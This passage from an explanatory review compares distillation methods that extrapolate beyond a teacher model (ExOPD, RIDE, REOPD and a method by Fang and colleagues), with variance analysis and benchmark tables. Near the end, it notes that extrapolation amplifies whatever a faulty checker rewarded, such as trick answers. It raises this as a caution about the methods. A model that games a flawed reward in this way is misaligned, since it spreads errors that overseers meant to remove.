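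Their argument concerns the training signal, which depends on which token the student happens to write next. Let a be log t − log s and let ρ be the implicit reward, log t − log r. The signal is a + (λ − 1)ρ, and its variance over the possible next tokens is

Var(a) + 2(λ − 1) Cov(a, ρ) + (λ − 1)² Var(ρ).

If the student matches the teacher, a is zero for every token and the first two terms vanish, but the last term remains and grows with the square of λ − 1. Extrapolating from noisy labels also multiplies their variance. RIDE avoids this noise because its target depends only on the text so far, not on the next token.

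The argument has a gap, however, because an ExOPD student is meant to go past the teacher. If it reached its target, log s would equal λ log t + (1 − λ) log r minus a constant. The signal would then be the same for every token, so its variance would be zero. The extra noise arises as the student moves from the teacher to the target, and it need not persist after that.

Li and colleagues measured the three terms at about 9,000 points in the answers of an ExOPD student. For that student, the variance was

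0.0096 − 0.0421(λ − 1) + 0.153(λ − 1)².

The middle term is negative, so a little extrapolation reduces the noise, which is lowest at about λ = 1.14. The next table compares this formula with the accuracy of the 1.5B student in single training runs.

| λ | Noise in ExOPD, relative to λ = 1 | ExOPD | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 52.9 | 54.3 |
| 1.15 | 0.7 | – | 55.2 |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 49.9 | 55.4 |
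| 1.35 | 1.4 | – | 55.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 46.2 | 52.4 |

At λ = 2 the noise is large and ExOPD does badly, as the argument predicts. But at λ = 1.25 the formula gives slightly less noise than at λ = 1, and ExOPD still lost three points. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a direction that was partly wrong or noise earlier in training. RIDE's signal has none of this noise. It improved on its λ = 1 control for λ from 1.15 to 1.35 but fell below it at 1.5 and 2, so a large λ can hurt even without the noise.

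Li and colleagues also argue for matching hidden states because the last layer, which turns them into token scores, passes on some changes much more weakly than others. About 80 per cent of the change that reinforcement learning made to the final hidden states, measured by squared size, lay in the third of directions with the least influence on the scores. These directions accounted for only 30 per cent of the change in the scores. A student that matches only probabilities therefore gets a weak signal about most of the change, and no direct signal about earlier layers. Even without extrapolation (λ = 1), matching hidden states beat matching probabilities by 1.6 to 9.9 points, so much of RIDE's lead over ExOPD comes from measuring the difference in hidden states rather than in probabilities.

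They also checked whether the direction mattered by replacing it with others of the same length. The 1.5B student scored 54.5 with no extrapolation, 55.0 with a random direction, 54.8 with the difference between the teacher and an unrelated model, and 56.4 with the true direction. About 0.5 of the 1.9 points gained could come from pushing the student in any direction. The other 1.4 points are evidence that the direction matters, though they are not much larger than the variation between runs.

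### A different λ for each token

*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps output probabilities but lets λ vary between 1 and 2 from token to token. λ is high where the student already agrees with the teacher and falls quickly as they diverge. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 50 per cent and the overall limit on extrapolation is at its maximum. λ is then 2 if the student also gives the token 50 per cent, about 1.44 at 45 per cent, and 1.02 at 40 per cent, which is almost plain distillation. The student therefore catches up with the teacher before going further. A controller also lowers the overall limit when the log-ratios in a batch are large or unreliable.

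The tests used the same kind of setup as Yang and colleagues' experiments. The programming averages are higher here because they give more weight to tests with more tasks.

| Model | Mathematics, one teacher | Programming, one teacher | Mathematics, both teachers | Programming, both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher for the subject | 46.0 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 63.5 |
| λ = 1 | 46.3 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 62.0 |
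| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 47.5 | 61.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 |
| REOPD | 47.7 | 63.5 | 47.0 | 63.3 |

This rerun confirms that ExOPD can beat the mathematics teacher, but not that it can beat the programming teacher at λ = 1.25. With one programming teacher, the best fixed λ was 1.5, which scored 63.6. So 1.5 isn't always too large, and a developer can't assume the best λ for one subject will be best for another. In all four settings, REOPD scored within 0.2 points of the best fixed λ or slightly above it, without a separate search for λ in each.

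The token limits matter mainly when λ is allowed to be large. When the controller could raise λ to nearly 2, removing the limits lowered REOPD's mathematics score from 47.7 to 43.4. With λ capped at 1.25, adding them raised the score by only 0.2 points over ordinary ExOPD. Sun and colleagues note that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. The method extrapolates most where the student and teacher agree, and it can't detect when both are wrong.

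The newest comparison is *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026). ExOPD stayed below the teacher in all five of its settings, which is less surprising because the students were smaller models or had a larger teacher. ExOPD beat plain distillation by 1.3 to 4.3 points in four settings but trailed it by 6.3 points in the fifth, where the teacher came from a different model family.

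Their own method sets the size of each push from the difference between the student and its pretrained base, the model before any chat training. It uses the teacher only to check direction, and blocks any push whose direction doesn't match the teacher's. An 8B student trained this way scored 76.1 in mathematics, above the 73.8 of its 30B teacher and the 67.0 achieved with ExOPD. Without the direction check, training kept amplifying a 1.7B student's existing tendencies until its answers shrank to between 5 and 13 tokens and it scored zero on every test.

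### Where the direction came from

Yang and colleagues trained the teacher by reinforcement learning on about 57,000 mathematics problems and 25,000 programming problems. The reward was 1 when the final answer was correct or the program passed all its tests, and 0 otherwise. The student is trained without an answer key, but the log-ratio between teacher and reference largely reflects what those rewards changed, so the student extrapolates in a direction that came from checking answers for correctness.

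Researchers also used true answers to choose the step size, λ. Yang and colleagues compared values of λ on the same seven tests used for their main results, then fixed it at 1.25. Li and colleagues chose 1.25 on the competition problems in their main comparison. The gains over λ = 1 remain, but neither group had to choose λ without knowing the results.

A developer who has an answer key can also continue the reinforcement learning, which may improve the model more, as the 1,200-step teacher shows. ExOPD is then a low-compute way to gain a little more from one teacher or to combine several. Improving on supervisors is harder without an answer key, and the direction of improvement then has to come from human or machine judgements.

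Extrapolation amplifies whatever those judgements rewarded, such as the longer answers in ExPO. Suppose a faulty checker accepts answers that use a certain trick, and reinforcement learning raises their share from 5 per cent in the reference model to 30 per cent in the teacher. At λ = 1.25, the student's target is 42 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the right answer that rose from 20 to 45 per cent, so it doesn't distinguish errors from improvements. Li and colleagues warn that their method could amplify a teacher's errors and biases in this way.

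The origin of the reference model also matters. ExPO failed with separately trained models, RIDE gained little from an unrelated reference, and ExOPD did better when the reference was the teacher's own earlier version. Two versions of a model from before and after one stage of training differ only in what that stage changed. Two people with unequal skill also differ in taste, background and habits, so the difference between them reflects skill less purely. The closest human equivalent would be one person's judgements before and after training or further thought, like the quick and slow judgements in an earlier section.

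It is also unclear how much of what the students learned was new. Yang and colleagues' student improved from about 22 per cent on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions to 63 and 56 per cent respectively. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B scored 61 and 49 per cent before any distillation, probably because it could reason at length. Much of the improvement in Yang and colleagues' student may therefore have come from regaining long reasoning, which they had switched off. The same may be true of Fang and colleagues' 8B student, which also started with long reasoning switched off.

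A direction built from problems with checkable answers might also help with questions whose answers nobody can check. In the closest test, described in the first section, the contrast between a mathematics expert and a weaker model slightly improved a student's answers to science questions.
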